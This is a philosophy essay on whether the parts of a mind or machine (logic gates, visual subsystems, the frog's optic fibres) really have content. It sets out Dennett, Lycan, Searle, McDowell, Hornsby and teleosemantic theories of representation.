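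An adding machine built from logic gates can be described without saying that its parts compare or remember anything. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. Suppose four wires carry each digit in binary, with a high voltage for 1 and a low one for 0, so that 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. One gate's output goes high only when the first digit's wires are low, high, high and high. This gate replaces the search for row 7 of the addition table, and another does the same for column 5. A third goes high only when both of these do, and it sets the output wires to the pattern for 12. The engineer needs a hundred gates like the third, one for each pair of digits, but none of them compares anything. A pair of gates replaces the part that keeps the carry. Each feeds its output into the other, so the pair stays in whichever of two states the last pulse put it in.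 Calling this "remembering" adds nothing to the description of the circuit.

It is harder to say whether "this register stands for 7" also becomes unnecessary. (A register is a small store, here the four wires and the circuit that holds their voltages steady.) In one sense it does, since an engineer can predict every voltage in the machine without mentioning numbers. But if the carry keeper sticks at low, the machine produces 52, even though every gate has still done what its inputs made it do. We have to say that the patterns stand for numbers in order to call 52 a mistake, or to explain why the working machine gets its sums right. So the decomposition has replaced "remembers" with a mechanism, but it has not replaced "stands for".

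Dennett saw that content raises its own regress problem. Balderas Rosas quotes his remark in *Brainstorms* that "something is a representation only for or to someone", which seems to require an inner reader for every inner message. Dennett answered that a computer's data structures work without a separate reader because the rest of the program responds to them appropriately. No part of the adder reads 0111 and then decides what to do with it. This answer removes the need for a reader, but it doesn't explain what makes 0111 represent 7.

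The example also makes the method look easier than it is. Everyone already knows a procedure for adding, and the woman may not use this one, since many people would work out 30 plus 32 instead. When Dennett breaks down the task of understanding English questions, one of the smaller jobs is to ignore irrelevant ways of parsing a sentence. Judging what is irrelevant might take as much intelligence as the original task. Attneave's point shows that an explanation in terms of homunculi can end, but researchers have to find out by trying whether it does for a particular capacity.

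### Small minds or temporary words

The mental words that a theorist applies to simpler and simpler parts can be read in more than one way. Perhaps the carry keeper really does remember, in a very limited way, and mentality diminishes by degrees. Or perhaps no part of the woman ever remembered anything, and "remembers" was only a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody had described yet. Dennett's writings support both readings.

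Some of Dennett's early remarks suggest that mental descriptions of a mind's parts are placeholders. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he wrote that a theorist who calls an event in the brain a message takes out a "loan of intelligence", and must repay it by analysing away whatever is supposed to understand the message. Sober also points out that Dennett's essay collection *Brainstorms* calls it a category mistake to say that something below the level of the person sees or believes.

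Keil retells a joke that shows the risk in treating mental words as placeholders. Someone explains radio by describing a dachshund so long that pulling its tail in Boston makes it bark in New York, then says that radio works the same way without the dachshund. Likewise, people who say that their inner viewer was only a metaphor have to say what does the viewer's job instead. They can do this for addition, because logic gates perform every step. They can't yet do it for much of psychology, where the explanations still depend on the mental words.

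Other passages in Dennett, such as his defence of half-beliefs in parts of the brain, suggest that the parts have simple mental states of their own. In 2008 he went further and said that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. He regretted calling the homunculi a committee and comparing the lowest of them to machines. He now thought that neurons have to compete for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks, whereas a computer's circuits get all the power they need. He called neurons "highly competent agents", though he put quotation marks around "want" and added that if neurons are conscious, then so is athlete's foot. This doesn't restart the regress, because a cell that strives for energy can't understand English, and biologists can explain the striving by the cell's machinery.

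A difficulty for this view is that a system may need many mental states to have any. Keil makes this point about Sigmund Freud's division of the mind into ego, id and superego. To struggle with the id, the ego must have its own interests and be able to give in or resist, and it is hard to see how it could do so without a whole psyche. If remembering similarly requires some grasp of what one remembers, a pair of gates does not remember even slightly. A defender can reply that "remember" has a thinner meaning when applied to gates, but must then explain what that meaning shares with the ordinary one.

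### The intentional stance and "Real Patterns"

Dennett's general theory of mind suggests a way to reconcile these passages. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict what it will do by assuming that it is rational and working out what it ought to believe and want. A person playing chess against a computer can't follow its circuits, but she can expect it to take an undefended queen. She could also take the *design stance*, and predict that each part will do its job, or the *physical stance*, and calculate from the physics. Balderas Rosas explains that the intentional stance has a second use in Dennett's work, as the first step in designing or analysing a system. The theorist specifies a task in mental terms, then takes the design stance to divide it among parts, and can repeat both steps for each part.

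Dennett denied treating beliefs as useful fictions, though many readers thought he did. His best-known defence, "Real Patterns" (1991), uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an "off" cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "on" cell stays on only if two or three are. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, including the movement of a group of five cells called a glider, which recovers its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Someone who follows gliders can predict what a large grid will do much faster than someone who applies the rules to every cell, though she will sometimes go wrong when gliders collide. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. He thinks that beliefs are real patterns in what people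 do.

The article is about the beliefs of whole agents, but one can apply its test to their parts. Suppose a chess program has a subsystem that looks for threats to the king. That description may be far shorter than a description of the subsystem's circuits, and it also fits other programs with quite different circuits. But saying that the carry keeper remembers the carry is hardly shorter than saying that its voltage stays where it was. By this test, mental words would be true of large, complicated parts and pointless for tiny ones, where they save no effort, with no sharp line between the two. Their being pointless for tiny parts would not show that they were false of large ones.

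If a short description predicts what a part does, that is good evidence of some real regularity in the part, but a defender of small minds needs to show more. A short description also works for a glider in the Game of Life, and nobody thinks that the glider wants to reach the corner of the grid. It takes a further argument to show that "looks for threats" is the right name for the regularity, since "responds to these board positions" might predict the part's behavior just as well.

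Breaking an inner agent into parts can also remove something that the theory needed. In *DJ Homunculus*, Curry (2026) discusses an account on which people have some choice about what they believe, because they can rerun a process of reasoning with different settings, as a DJ works a mixing desk. Curry says the claim that people choose their beliefs has some support if a single unified homunculus is in charge. If the DJ turns out to be a disorderly collection of algorithms, it is hard to justify calling their combined results the person's own voluntary choice, so the decomposition would explain the behaviour but not the choice.

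### Beliefs as states of a department

William Lycan holds that a person's beliefs are states of her parts, not just something her parts help to produce. His view, which he calls homuncular functionalism, likens a human being to a corporation whose departments interpret what comes in through the senses and produce suitable behaviour. A psychologist charts the departments, then charts the inside of each one. According to Stich's review of Lycan's *Judgement and Justification* (1988), this view implies that a person's judging that it is raining consists in a storage-and-playback mechanism in her holding a representation built like the sentence "it is raining".

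As with the boxer and his arm, this doesn't yet mean that the part believes anything. Lycan, however, thinks his theory positively suggests that some of these parts, or homunculi, do have beliefs, since many subsystems store representations of this kind. Parts of the visual system, for instance, would have beliefs about which way the eyeballs are pointing, or about texture gradients, the gradual changes in the grain of a surface that help people judge distance.

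Stich objects that Lycan's theory doesn't settle what a belief held by a part of the visual system would be about. Lycan offers two accounts of content. On the first, an inner state means that it is raining if it plays about the same role in inference as our sentence "it is raining". But a person's few thoughts about texture gradients connect with their other thoughts. Stich believes that if his texture gradients went badly wrong, he would lose his depth perception, have to give up driving, and get to the theatre in New York much less often. A part of his visual system can make none of these inferences. The second account traces a word's reference back to an occasion when someone named a thing they could perceive, and Stich has no idea how this account would apply to a symbol in the visual system.

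These objections rely on the same isolation that led Stich in 1978 to deny that such states are beliefs. They are weaker against the claim that a person's own beliefs are states of a part, because those states have the wide connections that the visual system's states lack. Lycan could keep that claim and give up the claim that the visual system has beliefs about texture gradients.

### Who assigns the zeros and ones

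John Searle thinks this strategy fails at the lowest level. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he considers a machine that multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, and adds by operating on binary numerals, until at the lowest level there are only zeros and ones. Searle says that cognitive scientists admit the machine doesn't really multiply, but insist that it really does manipulate zeros and ones. In his view, the zeros and ones aren't there either, because the circuit contains voltages and someone has chosen to count one voltage as 1. The decomposition therefore still relies on a homunculus, who now stands outside the machine and interprets it. This is harmless for an ordinary computer, where the user is the homunculus, but a brain has no user. Nizami makes a related complaint in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, that neuroscientists themselves stand in for the homunculus who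 is supposed to examine the incoming nerve impulses.

Preston finds two arguments in Searle. The first is that if computing only requires that someone could assign zeros and ones to a thing's states, then everything computes. Searle says the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. The second, which Searle considers deeper, is that computation is by definition the manipulation of symbols, and nothing is a symbol except relative to an observer, so computation is relative to an observer too.

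Causal accounts of computation answer the argument about the wall. David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a system runs a program only if its parts are connected in a way that would have taken them through the right steps given other inputs. If the woman had entered 28 instead of 27, the adder would have produced 63. Nothing about the wall ensures that its molecules would have moved differently to match the new input. Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. He denies that it helps with the deeper argument, because a physical state would still count as computational only after someone assigned it a role.

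Here Searle seems to assume what he needs to prove. He agrees that a thermostat is a thermostat because of its physical effects, whatever anyone thinks of it. A causal theorist says the same of an adder, except that the relevant effects are more abstract. They concern which differences in the input make which differences in the output, whatever the adder is made of. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* goes through Searle's arguments one by one and concludes that they need not trouble a realist about computation. Searle also compares the visual system to a nail, which doesn't compute how far to travel into the wood. But a nail has no separate parts whose states register the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, so a decomposition would have nothing to work with.

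He also argues that programs have no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, so they can't explain what a brain does. He cites the work of Lettvin and colleagues on the frog's eye as proper science, which he says is stated entirely in terms of anatomy and physiology. That is true of the passage he quotes, but not of the same paper's claims that fibres perform operations on the image.

Searle is right about the narrower point that the causal facts about a circuit don't settle which number a register stands for. Consider a gate whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes "and", since it gives 1 only for two 1s. If high counts as 0, it computes "or", since it gives 0 only for two 0s. The register that stood for 7 under the first coding stands for 8 under the second, though the causal facts are the same.

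Explaining a mind by simpler parts doesn't bring back the homunculus, because the simplest parts can be described physically, without the names "0" and "1". A part's output voltage can be high only when both its input voltages are high, and no one has to read anything for that to be true. This description leaves open what the parts' states represent. People settled that for a pocket calculator by printing a 7 on a key and connecting the display so that a 7 appears. Nobody has labelled the inputs to a brain, so if its states represent anything, something other than a label must make them do so.

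## The view that parts have content only as if

Some philosophers think that only whole creatures have content and that the states of a brain don't represent anything. A part of a brain has at most *as-if content*, which means that it behaves as though it had content when strictly it has none. Unlike Bennett and Hacker, these philosophers think that "this cell represents an edge" makes sense and often helps scientists, and they object only when someone takes it literally. One argument for this view is about what makes the behaviour of people and animals intelligible, and the other is about consciousness.

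### What tells the frog about the fly

John McDowell gives the first argument in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprint in *Vision and Mind*. He argues against a theory of consciousness that Dennett published in the 1970s. Dennett supposed that a great deal of content passes between the parts of a person's brain, and that she is conscious of the portion that becomes available to the system that controls her speech. Her own dealings with content would then be a matter of having access to some of the content already inside her.

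McDowell tests this idea on the frog. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" is the title of a paper by Lettvin and colleagues, and Dennett had liked the suggestion that it should have been "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog". McDowell thinks the original title was fine, because in talk of this kind one part passes messages to another, for instance to whatever controls the muscles, and no message goes to the frog. Dennett could at least point to the speech system to explain how a human being gets involved, but a frog has nothing like that. McDowell holds that the frog has access to its surroundings, and he finds it ludicrous to suppose that it learns about flies by gaining access to its own interior.

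So if anything tells the frog about the fly, it is the environment. This is a metaphor too, but McDowell thinks it has a literal truth underneath it, which is that the frog becomes informed that something small is moving over there. He finds no literal truth of this sort beneath the talk of eye and brain, and calls the content there "irreducibly metaphorical". His argument has five premises:

1. What a mechanism does depends on the physical form of its internal states, and those states mean nothing to the mechanism.
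2. If its states mean nothing to it, then neither the mechanism nor any of its parts really deals in content.
3. The perceptual machinery inside an animal is a mechanism of this kind.
4. An animal lives more or less competently in its surroundings, and against that background it makes sense to say that it literally becomes informed about them.
5. The machinery makes this competence possible, but the animal's being informed does not consist in anything the machinery does.

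It follows that the frog has content literally, but its optic nerve has content only "as if". In premise 1 McDowell borrows Dennett's description of the brain as a "syntactic engine", which responds to the shapes of symbols and not to what they mean. Premise 5 distinguishes what enables an animal to be informed of things from what being informed consists in. McDowell agrees that science must explain what enables it, since an animal filled with uniform jelly could not live competently anywhere, but he thinks that this doesn't explain what being informed consists in.

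The second premise is the most open to doubt, since a printed sentence has content without meaning anything to the page. McDowell can reply that the sentence gets its content from readers. He must then add that any content not borrowed in this way must mean something to the thing that has it, and he seems to assume this more than argue for it.

McDowell also warns that if real content consisted in as-if content, it would become little more than a way of talking. He is right, but this can't help show that the content inside an animal is only as if. If the nerve signals really have content, the frog's content can be built out of theirs and still be real.

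The argument applies to theories of early vision such as David Marr's. Marr proposed that the visual system gets from the pattern of light on the retina to a description of the scene, starting with places where the intensity of the light changes sharply. The psychologist J. J. Gibson insisted that perceiving is simply picking up information, not processing it, and Marr thought that Gibson had badly underestimated how hard the processing is. McDowell thinks that they were talking about different things, Gibson about what an animal does and Marr about the machinery that lets the animal do it. Marr's theory can therefore be excellent science, even though it is only as if the early stages of vision represent edges. The viewer sees whatever part of the world is in front of her, not a sketch of edges.

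### A metaphor that science cannot do without

McDowell insists that calling content "as if" does not debunk it. He thinks it may even be indispensable, because nobody knows how to make sense of an animal's machinery, or connect it with what the animal can do, without describing it as though it interpreted signs. Evidence also constrains the description. For example, someone who watches frogs may suppose that the eye reports bugs. If she then learns from the physiology that the eye reacts to any small moving speck, she corrects the message to "small moving speck". She also concludes that the frog itself is informed, at best, that something bug-like is there.

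People don't usually test metaphors against evidence. Nobody, for example, runs an experiment to find out whether Juliet is the sun or the moon. If evidence can show that "bug" was wrong and "speck" is better, one can fairly ask what more a literal description would need.

McDowell could answer that the physiology establishes only what triggers a response in the eye. That is a literal truth about information, and the metaphor enters when a theorist describes that information as a message the brain receives. But this answer makes it harder to call the metaphor indispensable. If the information and the causal facts explain how the machinery supports the frog's competence, a theorist could leave the messages out. If they don't, the messages explain something that nothing else does, and McDowell needs a better reason to deny that they are real.

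The adding machine suggests a way out. Just as an engineer had to mention numbers to call 52 a mistake, a biologist may need to mention specks in order to say whether the frog's eye has worked well or badly. McDowell can say that this standard belongs to the frog, which has to catch its food, and that the eye only inherits it. Talk of content would then be indispensable for showing how the machinery serves the frog, although the machinery had no content of its own. This position is consistent, but it makes the eye's content look less like a metaphor and more like the meaning of a word. A word gets its meaning from the people who use it, and it still literally has that meaning. (McDowell could also retreat to the claim that *people* can't follow the explanation without the metaphor, which is closer to treating content as a useful fiction.)

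### Reasons and the personal level

Jennifer Hornsby's version of the argument depends on the fact that people, unlike frogs, can state and defend their reasons for what they do. It draws on a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. On his view, to say that someone knows something is to place her in the *space of reasons*, where one can ask whether what she thinks is justified and what else it commits her to. Events in her nerves belong to what philosophers now call the *space of causes*, where one can ask only what brought an event about. It makes no sense to call a nerve impulse unjustified, though it may be weak or late.

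Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, argues that explanations by reasons are complete in their own way. Suppose you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster. If you had thought otherwise, you would have taken a different bus, so your thinking made a difference, and Hornsby holds that there is no deeper explanation of the same kind in your brain. Scientists can still find out how people are able to move their legs when they want to, or recognise a bus when they see one, but the answers don't explain again why you got on. Philosophers call this view *autonomism*. Hornsby finds it in Dennett's 1969 book, and thinks Dennett gave it up in the 1970s when he began to explain what a whole person does by the interaction of her subsystems.

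Hornsby therefore denies that the personal and subpersonal levels differ only as wholes and parts do. A gas can also be explained at two levels, since pressure and temperature belong to the gas and not to any one molecule. But both of those levels are impersonal, and facts about molecules also explain what the gas laws explain. She thinks nobody will ever explain people's actions through facts about their parts in this way, because a description of physical events inside you can't show that it was reasonable to get on the bus.

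Hornsby's main argument concerns action. Descartes thought that the soul moves the body by way of the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. When a woman raises her hand, her soul presumably wills the hand to go up, since she need never have heard of the gland. If the soul moves the hand directly, it has a magical power, like moving a cup across the room by willpower. If it moves the hand by moving the gland, it must know how glands affect hands, and it doesn't. Hornsby says that a physicalist who replaces the soul with a bit of the brain has the same problem, because bits of brain don't know such things either. She concludes that only a whole person has the power to move her hand when she wants to, and that the right answer to how she does it is that she just can.

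This argument works well against anyone who treats part of the brain as an agent. But most physicalists treat it as a cause, and causes don't need knowledge. A thermostat turns on a boiler without knowing how boilers work. The woman's trying to raise her hand, like the boxer's punch, could be an event in a part of her even though only she acts. Hornsby would say that an account that mentions only such causes leaves out the person who acted.

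Hornsby treats talk about subsystems much as McDowell does. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it doesn't believe anything. A psychologist may likewise treat part of a brain as though it had beliefs, to help explain how a person can do something. But Hornsby doesn't go as far as McDowell. She allows that scientists may posit states with representational content without assuming that this is the kind of content a person's beliefs have. Her argument is therefore about whether the frog's fibre could believe something, and leaves open whether it represents something.

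Hornsby adds that autonomism gives scientists more freedom. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Some philosophers infer that the brain must contain sentence-like symbols with the same structure as these thoughts. If explanations by reasons don't describe the machinery, the inference fails, and an ordinary thinker's brain could be a network of simple units without such symbols.

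### Creatures without reasons

A view that ties content to reasons has trouble accounting for creatures that can't give reasons. Fred Dretske, in another of the essays that Noe and Thompson collect, describes how Heinrich Klüver trained monkeys to choose the larger of two rectangles. The monkeys kept choosing the larger one when the sizes changed. It is natural to say that they took one rectangle to be larger and could have been wrong, although no monkey can justify its choice. The same goes for a baby who reaches for the nearer of two toys.

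Hornsby suggests in a note that animals may need their own distinction between the animal and its parts, with a different point from the one between persons and their parts. McDowell's essay avoids the problem, because he lets frogs have literal content from the start. That leaves him with two different kinds of literal content. In *Mind and World*, also published in 1994, he takes from Kant the thesis that the content of experience is already conceptual, as the *Critical Notice* (1996) of the book explains. Frogs presumably don't have concepts in that demanding sense, so their content must come from their competence alone.

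Some parts of animals look competent too. A white blood cell will pursue a bacterium, turn when it turns, and engulf it. If such behaviour is enough for a creature to count as informed about its surroundings, the cell seems to qualify, though it is part of a person. McDowell could object that the cell merely reacts to chemicals, but he counts the frog as informed even though, on his own account, its eye "simply reacts to any small moving speck". He would have to explain how much more than such reactions a creature needs. The example doesn't support crediting the optic nerve with content, since a nerve fibre doesn't move around or pursue anything.

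### Doing without the personal level

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that there is no personal level for content to belong to. He doesn't deny that people have beliefs or conscious experiences, but he claims that the best scientific models of intelligent behaviour mix such states freely with the ones philosophers call subpersonal, and that sorting them into levels adds nothing to the models. A model of how a driver brakes, for example, might include her belief that the road is icy, signals from her inner ear, and the speed at which the image of the car in front is growing on her retina. All of these affect when her foot moves, and they may modify one another's effects. The belief is different from the retinal signal, but Rupert argues that this doesn't show there is a personal level, just as the difference between gases and solids doesn't show that nature has a gaseous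 level.

Rupert also answers McDowell and Hornsby directly. Biologists study how skilfully frogs live in their surroundings, but in his view this research doesn't support a separate level that philosophers could investigate by reflection. Psychologists count the participants in their experiments, but he thinks this shows only that they keep track of whole organisms. He also notes that McDowell elsewhere explains belief by an ideal network of infinitely many rationally connected states, and he doubts that such states cause anyone's behaviour.

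He addresses his argument to philosophers who want the study of the mind to respect the sciences, and admits that it may not move others. An autonomist could reply that a model can predict when the driver's foot will move without explaining why braking was sensible. The argument doesn't refute the as-if view either, since doing without levels doesn't determine which states have content. But if the driver's belief and the retinal signal play the same sort of role in the same model, we need a further reason to treat the content of one as real and the content of the other as a metaphor.

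Drayson has a different doubt about autonomism. She thinks that autonomists are discussing Sellars's distinction between reasons and causes, not the personal/subpersonal distinction. If so, they and their opponents are not disagreeing. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that the two sides do disagree, and that both are trying to solve the *interface problem*, which is how personal and subpersonal explanations relate to each other.

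Dennett's 1969 book treats different mental phenomena differently. Like an autonomist, he held that we abandon the subject of pain altogether when we turn to the nerves. But he also wrote that a consideration is someone's real reason for acting only if the events that cause the action include one with that content, which sounds like functionalism. He also proposed replacing the ordinary word "aware" with two new terms that apply to whole people but whose criteria concern what happens inside them. One of the terms applies only if the person can report the experience.

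This is awkward for Hornsby's reading of the early Dennett, because the passage about reasons places an event with content among the causes of an action. It matters less to the dispute itself, which doesn't depend on what Dennett meant in 1969. There is also a more direct reason to think the disagreement is real, however each side defines "subpersonal". A functionalist believes that facts about the subsystems of your brain can explain why you got on the Westminster bus, and Hornsby denies it.

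### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

John Searle reaches the as-if view without relying on reasons or competence. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three remarks. A man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty. He says that his lawn is thirsty, because he hasn't watered it for a week. He also says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

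The first remark, if true, reports a real state with content, since thirst involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this *intrinsic intentionality*. By "intrinsic" he means only that the intentionality is genuine and doesn't come from anyone else, and he leaves open whether it involves relations to the outside world. The remark about the lawn is a figure of speech, so its intentionality is merely as if, which Searle says is not a kind of intentionality. The French sentence literally has a meaning, but only because French speakers use it to express what they think and feel. Searle calls this intentionality *derived*.

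Searle thinks that much scientific talk about parts of the body is only as-if talk, like calling a lawn thirsty. He quotes an article from the journal *Pharmacology* that describes the gut as highly intelligent, with "decision making ability", and reports that people often call its wall the "gut brain". He doubts that anyone seriously thinks the gut makes decisions as a brain does. He adds that if there were no difference between real and as-if content, everything in the universe would have a mind. For example, a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and as if it followed the rule that the distance fallen is ½*gt*², where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *t* is time.

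The stone example shows that literal content differs from as-if content, but not where the line between them falls. A neuroscientist can agree that stones and lawns have only as-if content and still think a cell in the visual cortex literally represents an edge, because an animal uses the cell's activity to find its way and nothing uses the lawn's dryness like that. Searle accepts that fleas and grasshoppers are hard cases. He also expects some as-if descriptions to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors become ordinary usage, though he thinks these meanings would not imply anything mental.

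### The connection principle

Searle holds that some unconscious states have real content but that those in early vision do not. *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990) proposes the *connection principle* to separate the two: an unconscious state has content of its own only if it could, in principle, become conscious.

Searle begins with the fact that we always represent things under some aspect. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, though these are the same stuff. He still has beliefs about water when he is in a dreamless sleep, but nothing is happening in him then except events in his brain. Searle thinks that no description of neurons could determine whether such a belief is about the stuff as water or as H₂O. It depends instead on the conscious thought the man would have if he woke up and considered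 the matter. A state that could never lead to such a thought would have no aspect, and therefore no content.

The brain's response to the mismatch between the two eyes' images in Julesz's dot patterns seems to fail this test, because the viewer never becomes aware of the mismatch. Stich denied only that such states are beliefs, while Searle also denies that they have content.

He replaces it with what he calls an inversion of the explanation. People once might have said that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to survive. Since Darwin, biologists have said that some mechanism turns the leaves, and that this kind of plant survives because turning them helps it to get energy. Searle wants a similar change in cognitive science. On the usual account, the visual system works out depth by following a rule about mismatches. Searle holds instead that neurons cause people to see depth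 in a regular pattern that is useful to them. A scientist can summarise this pattern in a rule, but in Searle's view nothing in the brain represents the rule. He concludes that what looks like psychology in theories of vision is sometimes better understood as speculation about the nervous system.

Fodor and Lepore object in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish real content from imitations. They add that cognitive scientists find this weak compared with the success of their own theories. That success is not decisive, because Searle's inverted explanations could keep all the same predictions. But the first complaint has some force. Searle's argument about water assumes that no facts about neurons, including how they connect to behaviour and to the world, could ever determine an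 aspect. A philosopher who has a theory of how such facts determine content will not accept that assumption.

In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether these deeply unconscious states count as mental. They could probably give up the word "mental" without changing any experiments. Giving up "represents" would be harder, and Searle's principle applies to that word too.

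The phrase "in principle" also raises a problem. Suppose surgeons could wire the cells that register the mismatch to the rest of a woman's brain so that she became aware of it. If that shows that the cells' activity could always have become conscious, the principle excludes very little. If it shows only that the operation gave the activity a content, then a stroke that cuts a memory off from awareness has presumably removed the memory's content. Searle would want to say that the memory has content and the cells' activity doesn't, so he needs to explain what, apart from wiring, makes only the memory the right kind of state to become conscious.

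Although Searle and McDowell agree about early vision, their premises conflict. Searle locates real content in the brain, and once wrote that each of us is a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull. McDowell replies that this is why we shouldn't identify ourselves with our brains, since it makes no difference to a brain whether its vat is bone or glass. If a brain had spent its whole existence in a glass vat, he would see no reason to suppose it had a mind in it, however normal its activity. So their agreement doesn't make the as-if view twice as secure, because if one of them is right about where real content is found, the other has reached the view from a false premise.

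### Content that starts from experience

Searle's position belongs to a family that philosophers call the phenomenal intentionality theory. "Phenomenal" refers to the felt side of mental life, or what it is like to see red or have an itch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), revised in May 2026, the weak version of the theory is that some states have their content just by being experiences. The strong version is that all contentful states are like this. Most supporters hold a moderate version, on which any other contentful states depend at least partly on experiences for their content. (These claims concern the contentful states that actually exist. They allow that there could have been content without consciousness.)

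Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue for the theory from examples like seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen looks as though it is at a certain place in a room. They think nobody could have that very experience without seeming to see objects in space, so the experience alone is enough for the content. If they are right, this establishes the weak version of the theory. The moderate version needs a further argument, because the example doesn't show that content can't arise in any other way.

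Even the moderate version doesn't imply that early visual states have content only as if, and its supporters disagree about whether they do. Searle denies such states any content, but Horgan, Tienson and Uriah Kriegel hold that at least some unconscious subpersonal states have content that depends on experience. A state can get such content through its connections to conscious states, in which case the response to the mismatch might qualify, since it helps to produce a conscious impression of depth. Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to it, so its content depends on the interpreter's experience. This resembles Searle's derived content, except that the interpreter need not exist. A few others, including David Bourget and Angela Mendelovici, think that some early visual states might have a phenomenal content of their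 own that the person is unaware of.

The moderate version is also compatible with accounts on which content comes from causal links between inner states and the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, consciousness might itself consist in an inner state's tracking something in the environment. All content would then start from experience, which would in turn start from tracking. To deny content to the frog's optic nerve, a philosopher would have to show that its signals don't track specks in the right way.

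## Theories on which internal states really have content

Since the 1970s, many philosophers have tried to explain how a brain state could have content even if nobody ever interpreted it, by working out what it takes for a signal in a nervous system to track something in the right way. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". Such a theory can appeal to causes, probabilities, evolution and learning, but not to meanings, beliefs or anyone's intentions, because it would then assume what it is supposed to explain.

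### The frog in a pond and in a laboratory

Information is a natural starting point for a theory of content because it doesn't depend on an interpreter. A state R carries information about a condition F when the probability of F given R, P(F | R), differs from the overall probability of F, P(F).

Suppose that one of the frog's convexity detectors fires whenever something small, dark and moving is in its patch of the visual field, and at no other time, and that this happens 1 per cent of the time. In the frog's pond, nine out of ten such things are flies and the rest are drifting seeds. The probability that a fly is in the patch is then 0.9 per cent in general and 90 per cent when the cell fires, so the firing carries information about flies. It also carries information about seeds, because it raises their probability from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

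An experimenter now takes the frog to a laboratory with no flies and flicks pellets past its eye, so every small dark moving thing there is a pellet. Although nothing inside the frog has changed, the cell's firing no longer carries any information about flies, because the probability of a fly is zero whether or not the cell fires. The firing now makes it certain that a pellet is present.

Information can't be false, so if the content of the firing were just the information it carries, the firing could never be wrong. It would correctly represent a pellet in the laboratory, and it would not be in error when a seed set the cell off in the pond. Saying that the firing represents whatever it makes most probable doesn't solve the problem, because the firing makes a fly only 90 per cent probable but makes "a fly or a seed" certain. Adding an alternative never lowers a probability, so the content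 would expand until it covered every possible cause. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out other reasons why the condition that a state makes most probable is often a bad candidate for its content. The activity of a group of neurons usually correlates best with the activity of other neurons. An animal may also sensibly rely on a sign that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is present, because missing one could be fatal.

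A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her thought, so on this theory the thought is about cats or crumpled paper, and she has made no mistake.

### What the firing is for

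*Teleological* theories of content add the idea of a biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. On the most common account, a thing's function is whatever past things of its kind did that led natural selection to favour them. A heart can therefore have the function of pumping even when it fails to pump. This gives a standard that a thing can fail to meet, although nobody set it. The standard also stays the same when the experimenter moves the frog, because it depends on what happened to the frog's ancestors.

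Fred Dretske proposed in the 1980s that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his definition, R indicates F only if the probability of F given R is 1 under local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels learn to ring them, it stops indicating this. In the pond, the frog's cell never indicated flies, because seeds also set it off. It did indicate something small, dark and moving, so that is the natural candidate for its content on Dretske's theory.

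Dretske saw that his theory had trouble ruling out causes closer to the cell as what its firing represents. The firing also indicates a small dark spot on the retina, and the frog's ancestors caught flies only because their cells responded to such spots. He illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. One can say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud was, or equally that they correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field.

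In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature's internal states have determinate content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, because then no fixed list of nearby causes covers all the ways. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. On this view, detectors that an animal is born with also lack determinate content. Dretske later required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

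Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. Her theory works well for honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and fly off. In Shea's hypothetical example, two seconds of waggling straight up corresponds to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Flying there in response to that dance helped earlier hives only when nectar was there, so the dance represents that there is nectar at that location.

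In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the firing represents frog food. Firing at a pellet is therefore an error, even if the pellet looks exactly like a fly. The firing can be wrong most of the time, as long as it was right often enough in earlier frogs for snapping to help them.

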